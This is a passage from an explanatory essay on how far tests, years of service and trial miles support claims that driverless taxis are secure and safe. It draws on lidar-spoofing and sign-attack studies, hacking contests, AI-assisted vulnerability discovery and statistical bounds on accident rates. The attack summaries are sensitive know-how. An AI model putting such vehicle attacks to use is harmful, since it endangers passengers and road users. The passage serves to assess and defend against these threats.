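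Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember signs, which makes it harder to hide a real sign from them but easier to fool them with a false one. Once such a car recognises a sign, it keeps the result until it has driven past the place, even if the sign has been out of sight for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments, independent of one another, and the attack works at each with a probability of 90 per cent, it hides the sign for the whole approach only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). A false sign needs to fool the car only once, so over the same ten moments an attack that works at each with a probability of 10 per cent succeeds about 65 per cent of the time.

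Memory can't fully explain why cars resisted the attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the one car that the attackers fooled had it. Wang and colleagues also tested only at 5 mph, on top of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Even so, they refuted both the belief that laboratory success rates carry over to cars on sale and the belief that those cars are immune.

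Driverless taxis often rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Earlier attacks on lidar had worked only at short range, on targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, so carmakers had reason to doubt that they mattered on real roads. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) placed their attacker at the roadside with special equipment and some knowledge of the sensor, but no access to the car. The attack began 110 metres from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. In at least 96 per cent of cases, the sensor failed to register an obstacle until the vehicle was within 20 metres of it, the braking distance they assumed. In a separate test, a vehicle run by Autoware, a widely used driving program, crashed hard into a mock car.

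These results show that the attack can work above walking pace, but nobody has yet combined them in one run. According to the project's website, Sato and colleagues kept the Autoware vehicle to 5 km/h in the hidden-obstacle test to avoid damaging the facilities. They worked at night on a private road. A commercial taxi that compares several kinds of sensor might have detected that something was wrong. But an attacker may need less equipment than they used. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), objects with no electronics added obstacles to a lidar's view or removed them, and made Autoware drive dangerously.

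### Hacking contests

At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest, teams win money for breaking into car equipment by exploiting flaws that the manufacturers don't yet know about. In January 2026, the organisers paid out $1,047,000 for 76 new flaws in three days (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). A year earlier, they paid $886,250 for 49 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025).

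The targets were entertainment systems, chargers for electric cars and an operating system for vehicles. One team took over a Tesla's entertainment system after plugging in a USB device. The 76 flaws show that equipment on sale from established brands can still have many left to find. They don't show that a stranger can crash these cars, because nobody attacked steering, brakes or self-driving software. An attacker can start with the entertainment system and work towards the brakes, as Valasek and Miller did with the Jeep's radio, but they needed further steps to get from the radio to the car's internal network.

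The failures are more useful for judging attack tests. Childs lists five failed attempts on the first day and three on the second. In seven of these eight cases, another team broke the same device during the contest. Some of the teams that failed had evidently found a flaw but couldn't make their attack work in the time allowed. A manufacturer that hired only one of those teams would have received a clean report on a device that others could break within days.

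The eighth device, a charger, withstood the only team that attacked it. That team went on to win the contest, so its failure is stronger evidence of the charger's security than a beginner's would be. But the team had limited time, and a criminal could keep trying for longer.

### How to read a test in which the attackers fail

Suppose four testers have the source code for software release 12 and a taxi running it. They spend six weeks trying to take control of the brakes, and fail. The company then knows that this team, with this access, time and budget, did not break release 12. Any wider conclusion needs a further argument, such as that real attackers will be less skilled, or that release 13 changes only the passenger's screen.

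A report of a clean test is therefore of little use unless it records those conditions, what counted as success, and whether the testers stopped because they ran out of time or ideas. The attackers' level of access matters most. The red team that attacked the rebuilt military drones had the source code and design documents, so its failure is also some evidence about what thieves could do with such documents. Wang and colleagues' attackers knew nothing about the software inside the cars, so the 28 failed combinations don't show what a former employee could do. The six-week test of the taxi took 24 person-weeks, an amount of work a hostile state could do in a day.

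Research on lidar shows how quickly a clean test result can become weaker evidence of security. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes one series of experiments intended to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that did not exist. The experiments used several variations of the best attack known at the time, and all of them failed. *You Can't See Me* (2023) then reported success in hiding a real obstacle from Apollo's obstacle detector. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90 per cent of the sensor's data points for an obstacle with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. The failed attempts in 2019 had tested only one family of attacks with one purpose.

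If two teams search the taxi for flaws separately, the company can compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws, the second finds 8, and 4 of the flaws are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, its 8 suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain unfound. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, but even a low estimate can show the company that it has more work to do.

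Even when teams often find the same flaws, others may remain. By the third day of the 2026 contest, teams had broken one model of entertainment system ten times, and several of those attacks used the same flaws. Two more teams then broke it with flaws that no earlier contestant had used.

A failed attack is good evidence for the narrower purpose of checking a repair. If a team breaks into a taxi, the company fixes the fault, and the same team then fails with the same attack, the fix has worked against that attack. The testers can repeat the attack on every later release with little effort, to check that the old fault hasn't come back.

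### Why quiet years are weak evidence

By Herley's argument, no number of years without incident can show that a system is secure. Years of service do seem to expose a system to more attackers than a six-week test does, since the whole world has had a chance to attack it. One might still expect a long record without incident to be evidence that an attack is less *likely*, just as accident-free miles are evidence against a high accident rate.

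Failure-free miles can be turned into a limit on the accident rate because ordinary driving is something like a random sample of the situations that the taxis will meet. The formula does not apply to attacks, because attackers choose both the input and the moment. The input may be one that no ordinary trip would ever produce, in which case 500 million miles are as unlikely to reveal the flaw as 50 million. Someone who has found a way to stop every taxi may also wait for a day when stopping them does the most harm, and until then the company's figures look perfect.

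A simple model shows how little the quiet years can contribute. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the taxis had a serious flaw when they went into service, and a chance *q* that attackers find and use such a flaw in any one year. After *n* years without an attack, the chance that the flaw is there is

*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

If the initial chance of a flaw, *p*, is 50 per cent and the yearly chance that someone would exploit it, *q*, is 10 per cent, five years without a successful attack lower the chance of a flaw to 37 per cent. If *q* is only 1 per cent, because hardly anyone is trying, the chance is still 49 per cent. The company can't tell from the record which *q* is right. A small new fleet in one city may have had no attacks because nobody thought it worth attacking.

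*q* also changes over time. Suppose it was 10 per cent for five years, and then a new tool raises it to 50 per cent. The chance of a successful attack in the sixth year is half of 37 per cent, or about 19 per cent. After five clean years, the fleet is almost four times as likely to suffer a successful attack as it was in its first year, when the chance was 5 per cent.

The model covers only the number of attacks, but a company also has to consider their size. Ordinary faults tend to appear in one car at a time, so an early accident gives warning before many people are hurt. If attackers can exploit a flaw remotely on identical cars, the first attack anyone notices may involve all 1,000 taxis. The company can count only the attacks it notices, so it may record a year without attacks even though an intruder has copied the control-room passwords and not yet used them.

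### Old flaws in well-examined software

In April 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported using a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used programs for unknown flaws (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw would have let an outsider crash the computer over a network. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

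A second, less serious flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg had been deliberately and extensively tested during its long service, including by *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program millions of random files and checks for crashes. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw. Years of normal playback could not have exposed it either, because ordinary videos never come near the condition that triggers it.

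The model also lowered the skill an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a way into a program and had a complete, working attack the next morning. A threat model written in 2020 might reasonably have assumed that only a few experts could do this.

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public saw only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that its human experts had checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 per cent of them. It did not report how often the model's unfiltered output raised false alarms, and similar models had invented plausible flaws in correct code. Schneier and Lie also expected the model to be weaker on software unlike its training material, such as industrial controls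 and older embedded systems. Much of the software in a car is of this kind. They thought an attacker with expert knowledge of such a field could compensate for this weakness.

The blog flyingpenguin was harsher. Its post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) complains that Anthropic presented as exceptional what cheap models could also do. Another of the flaws was a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. After it became public, a security company gave the faulty code to eight freely available models, and all eight detected the flaw. Carlini replied that he had found it earlier with Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic meant to show the working attack, not the detection. The blog corrected its account of who had found what but kept its main criticism. It also pointed out that a person had chosen the target and built the software in which the model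 worked.

These are good objections to Anthropic's claims about its model, but they do not make long service better evidence of security, because the flaws were real and others could check them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced OpenBSD's repair of 25 March 2026 and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had begun to receive many AI-written reports of genuine flaws. If cheap models can also find such flaws, more people can attack old software, and its unbroken record is even weaker evidence that it is secure.

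The complaint about selected successes limits what we can conclude, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many old programs the model searched without finding anything serious. We know from the two flaws that a serious fault can survive decades of service and expert scrutiny, but not how often this happens. Scrutiny does have some effect. Carlini and colleagues think that experts have already found almost all the trivial flaws in such heavily examined programs, so the remaining ones are hard to find. A taxi component that has run for ten years without anyone looking inside it could still have flaws that are easy to find.

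### When trusted cryptography weakens

Cryptography is perhaps the best case for trust based on experience. Designers publish their methods, and experts spend decades trying to break them. A method that survives is trusted more than almost any other part of a computer system, although most methods in use have no proof that they are hard to break.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects the findings with a warning that the US National Security Agency had issued days before. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and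 say that a newer set of American standards is unaffected. They had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

The statement describes a tradition in which systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is sensible, but the trust depends on who made the attempts. Decades of failure by human mathematicians are evidence only of what human mathematicians could do with the methods they had. When a new kind of attacker arrived, that evidence no longer applied, although the cryptography had not changed. Two companies also made their discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that others could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point when they note that American laboratories are not the only ones.

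This matters to the taxi company, which hopes to prove that the brake controller acts only on signed messages, because the proof would assume that nobody else can produce a company signature. If the signature method turns out to be weak, a stranger could brake the taxi even though the theorem is still true. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods or named any affected systems, so the company can't yet tell whether its own signatures are at risk. In the meantime, the company could usefully work out how fast it could replace them in every car.

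### What years of service do show

A company that has run a fleet for years has dealt with flaws, reports, false alarms and perhaps small intrusions. It can use these to measure how quickly it detects, blocks and repairs a problem and returns to normal. Unlike a count of years without a serious incident, these times measure events that happened, and many of them do not depend on which flaw comes next.

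The Jeep recall shows why the company should measure each step separately. The mobile network operator blocked the route into the cars on 23 July 2015, two days after the *Wired* article, without owners having to do anything. The software repair took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38 per cent of the total, as remedied by the October 2015 report, 68 per cent by January 2016 and nearly 99 per cent by July 2017. In its closing report, NHTSA judged that the measures appeared to have removed the routes a remote attacker could use to affect control of the vehicle. A single figure for "time to fix" would not have shown that the network block came within two days of the article while the repair took two years to reach nearly all the cars, or that 18 months passed between the first test and the first update for cars on the road.

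The taxi fleet drives about 5,700 miles an hour on average. If the company takes three hours to block an attack after somebody discovers the flaw, its taxis drive about 17,000 miles while vulnerable, and if it takes 18 months, they drive 75 million. Because the company can update its taxis over the network, it should respond much faster than a manufacturer that has to write letters to owners.

Fast repair matters more as flaws become easier to find. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people had to check each report before sending it on. An organisation that can repair ten flaws a month can keep up if people find five a month, but not if they find five hundred.

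A company can measure detection times only for the intrusions it eventually discovered. Drills can reduce this problem. If testers stage 20 intrusions without warning the control room, and the staff notice 17, the company learns how long detection takes and that it misses some attacks altogether.

Recovery needs practice as well, because an attack may disable the tools that the company would use for repairs. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer interviewed by 林, expects that malicious software could force driverless cars to stop running until somebody fixes the problem. If the intruder has damaged the update system, technicians may have to visit every taxi. At half an hour per car, 20 technicians would need 25 hours to restore a fleet of a thousand taxis, which might be standing in the street in the meantime.

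### The taxi fleet after five quiet years

After five years and 250 million miles, the taxi company knows of no successful attack. It would like to cite this record as support for claim (a), that no outsider can command the brakes remotely, but the record adds very little. It rules out a flaw that somebody found early and used openly, but not one that nobody has looked for or that somebody has found and is keeping for later.

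The software's age is weak evidence of security, whether the code is new or old. The driving program changes every few weeks, so the current release has almost no service record. The code that reads incoming messages may not have changed since the first day, but FFmpeg was in the same position. For five years the message-reading code has handled ordinary messages, not the kind an attacker would send.

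Suppose the company has also had outside testers attack the taxis every year, with full access to the source code. They found 40 flaws, 3 of them serious. The company blocked each serious flaw within a day and repaired it in every car within two weeks. The control room noticed the intrusion in 17 of 20 unannounced drills, usually within an hour. The company can now support a different claim, that it can protect the whole fleet within a day when someone reports a serious flaw.

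That claim would still hold if a better hacking tool appeared, as long as flaws did not turn up faster than the staff could handle them. It does not cover an attacker whose first move is to stop all the taxis at rush hour, or an intrusion like the three that the control room missed. For those cases the company needs limits that work even if nobody notices the attack, such as a brake controller that will not stop the car on a level crossing, whoever gives the order.

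## How many trial miles support a claim about accidents

A long clean record is better evidence about accidents than about attacks. For claim (b), that the taxis cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the company can calculate how many trial miles it needs. The number is large because human drivers drive many miles for each death they cause.

### A record without deaths

Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance *F* of a death, whatever happened in the miles before it. A taxi then completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − *F*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*nF*) when *F* is small. After a clean record of *n* miles, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of *F* at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Solving e^(−*nF*) = 0.05 gives *nF* = 3.0, so the bound is

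*F* = 3 / *n*

The taxi company has driven 250 million miles in five years. If nobody has died, the bound is 3 divided by 250 million, or 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, puts the rate for all US traffic in 2013 at 1.09. Five years without a death therefore support a claim that the taxis are roughly as safe as human drivers, but not claim (b), that they are safer. The company would need 275 million miles without a death just to lower the bound to 1.09.

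The 95 per cent is a property of the test, not the probability that the taxis are safer than human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would cause 2.7 deaths on average in 250 million miles, but about one such fleet in 15 would cause none by luck. Even a fleet with half that death rate would have a 74 per cent chance of causing at least one death over the same distance. One death would raise the upper bound on the death rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, and a second would raise it to 2.5.

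The number of miles needed depends on the confidence level chosen. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough to claim that the vehicles match human drivers' safety, while 99 per cent confidence would require 422 million.

Claims about more frequent accidents need fewer miles to support them. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the taxis injure people no more often than human drivers do. The taxi fleet drives that far in four weeks. A real fleet is unlikely to do so without an injury, but the company could still learn fairly quickly whether its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance. It would need a further argument to support a claim about deaths, because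 a fleet that avoids most ordinary collisions may still have a rare fault that kills.

### Showing an improvement on human drivers

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, a scale that one fleet, Waymo's, has since reached. Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes far longer. Their formula for the distance is

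*n* = *r* × (*z* / (*h* − *r*))²

Here *h* is the human death rate, *r* is the fleet's true rate, and *z* depends on how often the company will tolerate a wrong answer. If the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of calling a fleet safer when it isn't, *z* is 1.645, and a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers needs a trial of 5 billion miles. A trial of that length has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 per cent increases *z* to 2.487 and the distance to 11 billion miles, which would take the taxi company more than 220 years to drive.

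Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, demonstrating a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 215 billion miles for a fleet 5 per cent safer than human drivers. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to show, but a fleet with half the human death rate would still need more than a billion, or over 20 years of the taxi company's driving.

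The human rate can also change during a trial that long. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company aiming in 1994 to be 20 per cent safer than that year's drivers would have set a target of about 1.4, but by 2013 the average driver was safer than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and would also need other kinds of evidence.

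### What engineers already knew about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aircraft rules commonly require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

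In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testing one copy until that failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

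Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, they derived the chance that a system which has run for time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t*:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so an observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. By the same rule, the taxi company has an 83 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a death, an even chance of driving another 250 million miles without one, and a one in eleven chance of driving another 2.5 billion, ten times its record so far.

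Taxis are easier to test than aircraft in this respect. The human death rate at 25 mph is about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, so taxis have to meet a far less strict standard. The company also collects evidence from 1,000 cars every day. It can therefore learn something useful about deaths from trials within years, whereas the aircraft engineer would wait centuries. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

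### Starting from what is already known

The failure-free formula ignores everything the engineers know about the taxi's design. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. An assessor gives each possible accident rate a probability, then updates these probabilities, together called the *prior*, with the road record. But nobody has good grounds for a complete prior, so the assessor has to make up some of its details. When the record contains few deaths or none, those details can determine the answer.

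Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only two statements from the assessor. The first is how confident she is, before any road trial, that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal. In their main example, she is 90 per cent confident that the car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The second is a lower limit on the death rate, which no car could beat because tyres burst and engines fail. They set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

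Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the company's claim after the trial, so no unstated assumption can make the car look safer than the evidence warrants. If nobody has died, this prior gives a 90 per cent probability that the car only just meets the goal and a 10 per cent probability that its death rate is only just above the limit that the company claims.

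Suppose the company claims that its car is as safe as a human driver. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, so the trial has to multiply them by about 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car that meets the goal would do so 99 per cent of the time and a car with the human death rate only 47 per cent of the time. The failure-free formula requires 275 million miles, so the prior knowledge cuts the driving needed by three quarters.

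A more sceptical assessor, who is 10 per cent confident that the car meets the goal, starts with odds of 1 to 9. The trial must multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. After the taxi company's 250 million miles, the first assessor would be 99 per cent confident of parity and the second 62 per cent. Neither could use the record to claim that the taxis are more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because neither has stated a belief about rates below that goal.

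The reduction in required miles disappears if somebody dies. This table gives the miles that Zhao and colleagues calculate are needed for 95 per cent confidence. The first figures use a uniform prior, which treats all accident rates as equally likely at the start, and the second use their own method with the 90 per cent assessor.

| Deaths in the trial | Claimed limit, per 100 million miles | Miles with a uniform prior | Miles with the conservative method |
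|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |

The paper also lists lower "classical" figures for the last two rows. Those figures come from Kalra and Paddock's test of whether a fleet's rate is below the human rate of 1.09, a claim that is easier to support than the ones in the table.

The conservative method is so demanding after a death because the worst prior changes. The assessor said only that the car probably meets the goal, so it may be far safer than the goal, even at the floor, where it would almost never kill anyone. In the second row of the table, one death is about 4 million times more likely per mile for a car at the claimed limit than for a car at the floor, so a death is strong evidence against the car being that safe.

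For the taxi company, a single death in its 250 million miles would cut the first assessor's guaranteed confidence in parity from 99 per cent to almost zero. The company would then need about 1.6 billion miles in total by the same method, compared with 435 million by the conventional calculation. The drop means that the assessor's two statements are too vague to support the claim once somebody has died, not that the taxis have become dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the floor, which is little more than a guess. If the assessor sets it at one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement falls from 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion. An assessor with evidence that the car is unlikely to be near the floor could add that as a third statement and get a less extreme answer.

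The 90 per cent needs support too. Zhao and colleagues suggest this support might come from a separate safety system, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software fails. An assessor could ask how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults.

A strong prior belief is hard to justify when the goal is to be 100 times better than human driving. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the company would need eight earlier fleets that had all met the goal. Confirming even one of those successes from its road record alone would take more than 27 billion miles without a death.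 The prior therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as proofs and component tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs investigation, and their method, which protects the company from errors in the statistics, does not correct for an assessor who starts out too confident.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car in the trial is the same as the car that will carry passengers. If the taxi company releases new driving software every four weeks, it will have used 65 versions in five years, each for fewer than 4 million miles. If the current version has caused no deaths, its record gives an upper bound of about 78 deaths per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate. To support a lower bound, the company must argue that miles driven by earlier versions also count for the current one.

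Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong that argument has to be. They start with an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the 90 per cent assessor to accept parity. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if she is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The taxi company would take four and a half months to drive 19 million miles, and it would release several more updates before it finished.

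The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking the old version met the goal, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse. An even longer clean record for the old version can eventually make the claim about the new one harder to support. It suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which makes it more believable that the new one is worse.

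A history of improvement is not enough to support a claim about accidents either. Developers often record *disengagements*, the occasions when a human safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) analyses 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. It fits several models of how software improves as engineers remove faults, checks each model's past forecasts against what happened, and corrects the forecasts for bias. Its best estimate was that the next disengagement would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

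That is useful for planning tests, but no such model can show that the latest update has made the car worse until the new version starts to fail. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs, since there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A nervous safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and one who trusts the software may miss a real hazard. If regulators judged companies by their disengagements, a company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to intervene less.

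Butler and Finelli tested whether extrapolating from a falling failure rate could shorten the trials. They took six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate had fallen with each bug that the programmers removed, and assumed that the trend would continue. For one program, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

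A company can still use some of the evidence from earlier trial miles if it limits what an update can change. Suppose a small, separate program controls emergency braking and stays the same from one release to the next. The miles driven with earlier releases are still relevant to that program, but only partly, because new driving software may put it in situations that did not arise in those miles.

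### New places, shared causes and missing reports

Changing the operating domain has much the same effect as changing the software. Zhao and colleagues use one calculation for both, so a company that is 99 per cent sure that a second city is no more dangerous than the first needs the same 19 million extra miles there. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer developed a method for planning road tests that assumes testers cover the whole operating domain evenly (*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, 2017). They warn that testing some situations more than others may lead to wrong conclusions.

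The error can be large, as an example with rain shows. Suppose that 2 per cent of the taxis' 250 million miles were in heavy rain. Those 5 million miles alone give an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles. This hardly matters in the first city, where heavy rain is rare. But in a city where 20 per cent of driving is in heavy rain, crashes in those conditions could add up to 12 deaths per 100 million miles of all driving and still be consistent with the record, which is ten times the bound the company calculated for its whole fleet.

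The formula also assumes that accidents happen independently of one another. Morton and colleagues consider this reasonable for rare events that arise by chance in traffic, but it is doubtful for taxis that share their software. If the main danger is a faulty update or a flash flood that would kill ten people in different taxis on the same day, the clean record limits the rate of such events to 1.2 per 100 million miles, but the rate of deaths only to 12 per 100 million miles.

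Trial miles also provide less evidence when the vehicles share the same conditions. A thousand taxis driving the same streets on the same dry afternoon add thousands of miles to the record but almost no evidence about fog. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate how much correlated failures would weaken their 2020 results, leaving that to future work.

Finally, the count of deaths must be complete. Few road deaths go unnoticed, but someone must decide whether to count a pedestrian who dies in hospital three weeks after a collision, or a motorcyclist who swerves to avoid a stopped taxi and hits a wall. If the company wrongly leaves out one such death, it will report a bound of 1.2 instead of 1.9.

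Less serious accidents raise a larger problem, because human drivers do not report all of theirs. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true rate of 382. An autonomous taxi fleet whose sensors record every collision might count 250 over the same distance. The fleet would look worse than human drivers if compared with their reported rate, but much better if compared with their estimated true rate.

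### Simulation and scenario tests

A company can simulate far more miles than it can drive on roads. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance its cars had driven themselves on public roads. If each simulated mile counted as much as a road mile, and no deaths occurred in the simulations, the upper bound on the death rate would be 0.03 per 100 million miles.

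Simulated miles do not count in full, because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers put in. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they left out a deadly one, such as a kind of flooded road, then a trillion clean simulated miles leave that chance at 10 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run has passed.

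Bloomfield and colleagues compared a simulator with real equipment, using a self-driving golf cart. Its software recognised objects in camera images and combined them with distances from a laser sensor. They tested the software first in a fully virtual street and then in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers in front of a panel with a picture of a car. The laboratory tests revealed three problems that had not appeared in the virtual tests: the software often classified the panel as a bed, the cart missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and after a single braking command it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely.

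In the laboratory, the panel had a lot of white space around the car, which probably contributed to the confusion with a bed, and the team had to shorten the distances to fit the room. The simulator could not keep up with real time, and its timing varied from run to run, so the same test did not always give the same result. If any later release of the software does better in such a simulator, the improvement may come from the timing.

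Simulation is more convincing when engineers use it to find faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The team deliberately gave the car a simple driving program with weaknesses. A learning algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the size of the car's sensor errors, and searched for the most likely sequence of events that ended in a collision. The search revealed that the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it could hit a person who moved quickly from the kerb. A search like this can expose a fault that random driving would take a very long time to reach. It does not show how often the fault would kill someone, because "most likely" depends on a model of how pedestrians walk, which was very simple in this experiment.

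Scenario tests can help estimate the accident rate if road miles show how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a child has run into the road in front of the taxis 2,500 times in 250 million miles, or once every 100,000 miles, and the taxis have never hit one. By the failure-free formula, the chance of a collision in each encounter is at most about 1 in 800. The company then simulates 30,000 versions of the encounter, with speeds, distances and lighting drawn at random from the real cases, and again the taxi never hits the child. If the simulator is accurate, the upper limit falls to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of encounters gives at most one such collision per billion miles. To show this from its road record alone, the company would need 3 billion miles.

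The calculation covers one hazard, and the company would have to repeat it for every other hazard it can think of. The total would still leave out the hazards nobody thought of, so the company also needs road miles to discover them. If the taxis keep meeting new kinds of dangerous situation after 250 million miles, the list of hazards is far from complete, however well the taxis handle the ones already on it.

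Before simulated miles can count towards a death rate, the company also has to show that the simulator is accurate enough. The simulated taxi must run the same software release as the real one, with the same timing. Simulated sensors must cause the software to misread its surroundings about as often as real ones do, and in the same ways. Engineers can check this by replaying real encounters in the simulator and comparing the simulated taxi's behaviour with the real one's. They can also plant known faults in the software to see whether the program that assesses the runs detects them.

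A stricter test is to predict something that nobody knows yet. The company might use the simulator to forecast how often its taxis will brake hard in a new district, then drive there with safety drivers and compare. Hard braking is common enough to expose a bad simulator within weeks. Good forecasts of hard braking are weaker evidence that the simulator is right about fatal crashes, because the company may have no real fatal crashes to compare with its predictions. Track tests with dummies can provide some of the missing cases, at speeds and distances too dangerous to try with people.

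## What the record of driverless fleets shows

Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, by the end of June 2026. That is slightly more than the imaginary taxi company's 250 million. About a third of the miles were in Phoenix, and most of the rest were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. No other company has published a comparable record, so most of the evidence on the accident rate of driverless cars comes from this fleet.

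### Counting the crashes

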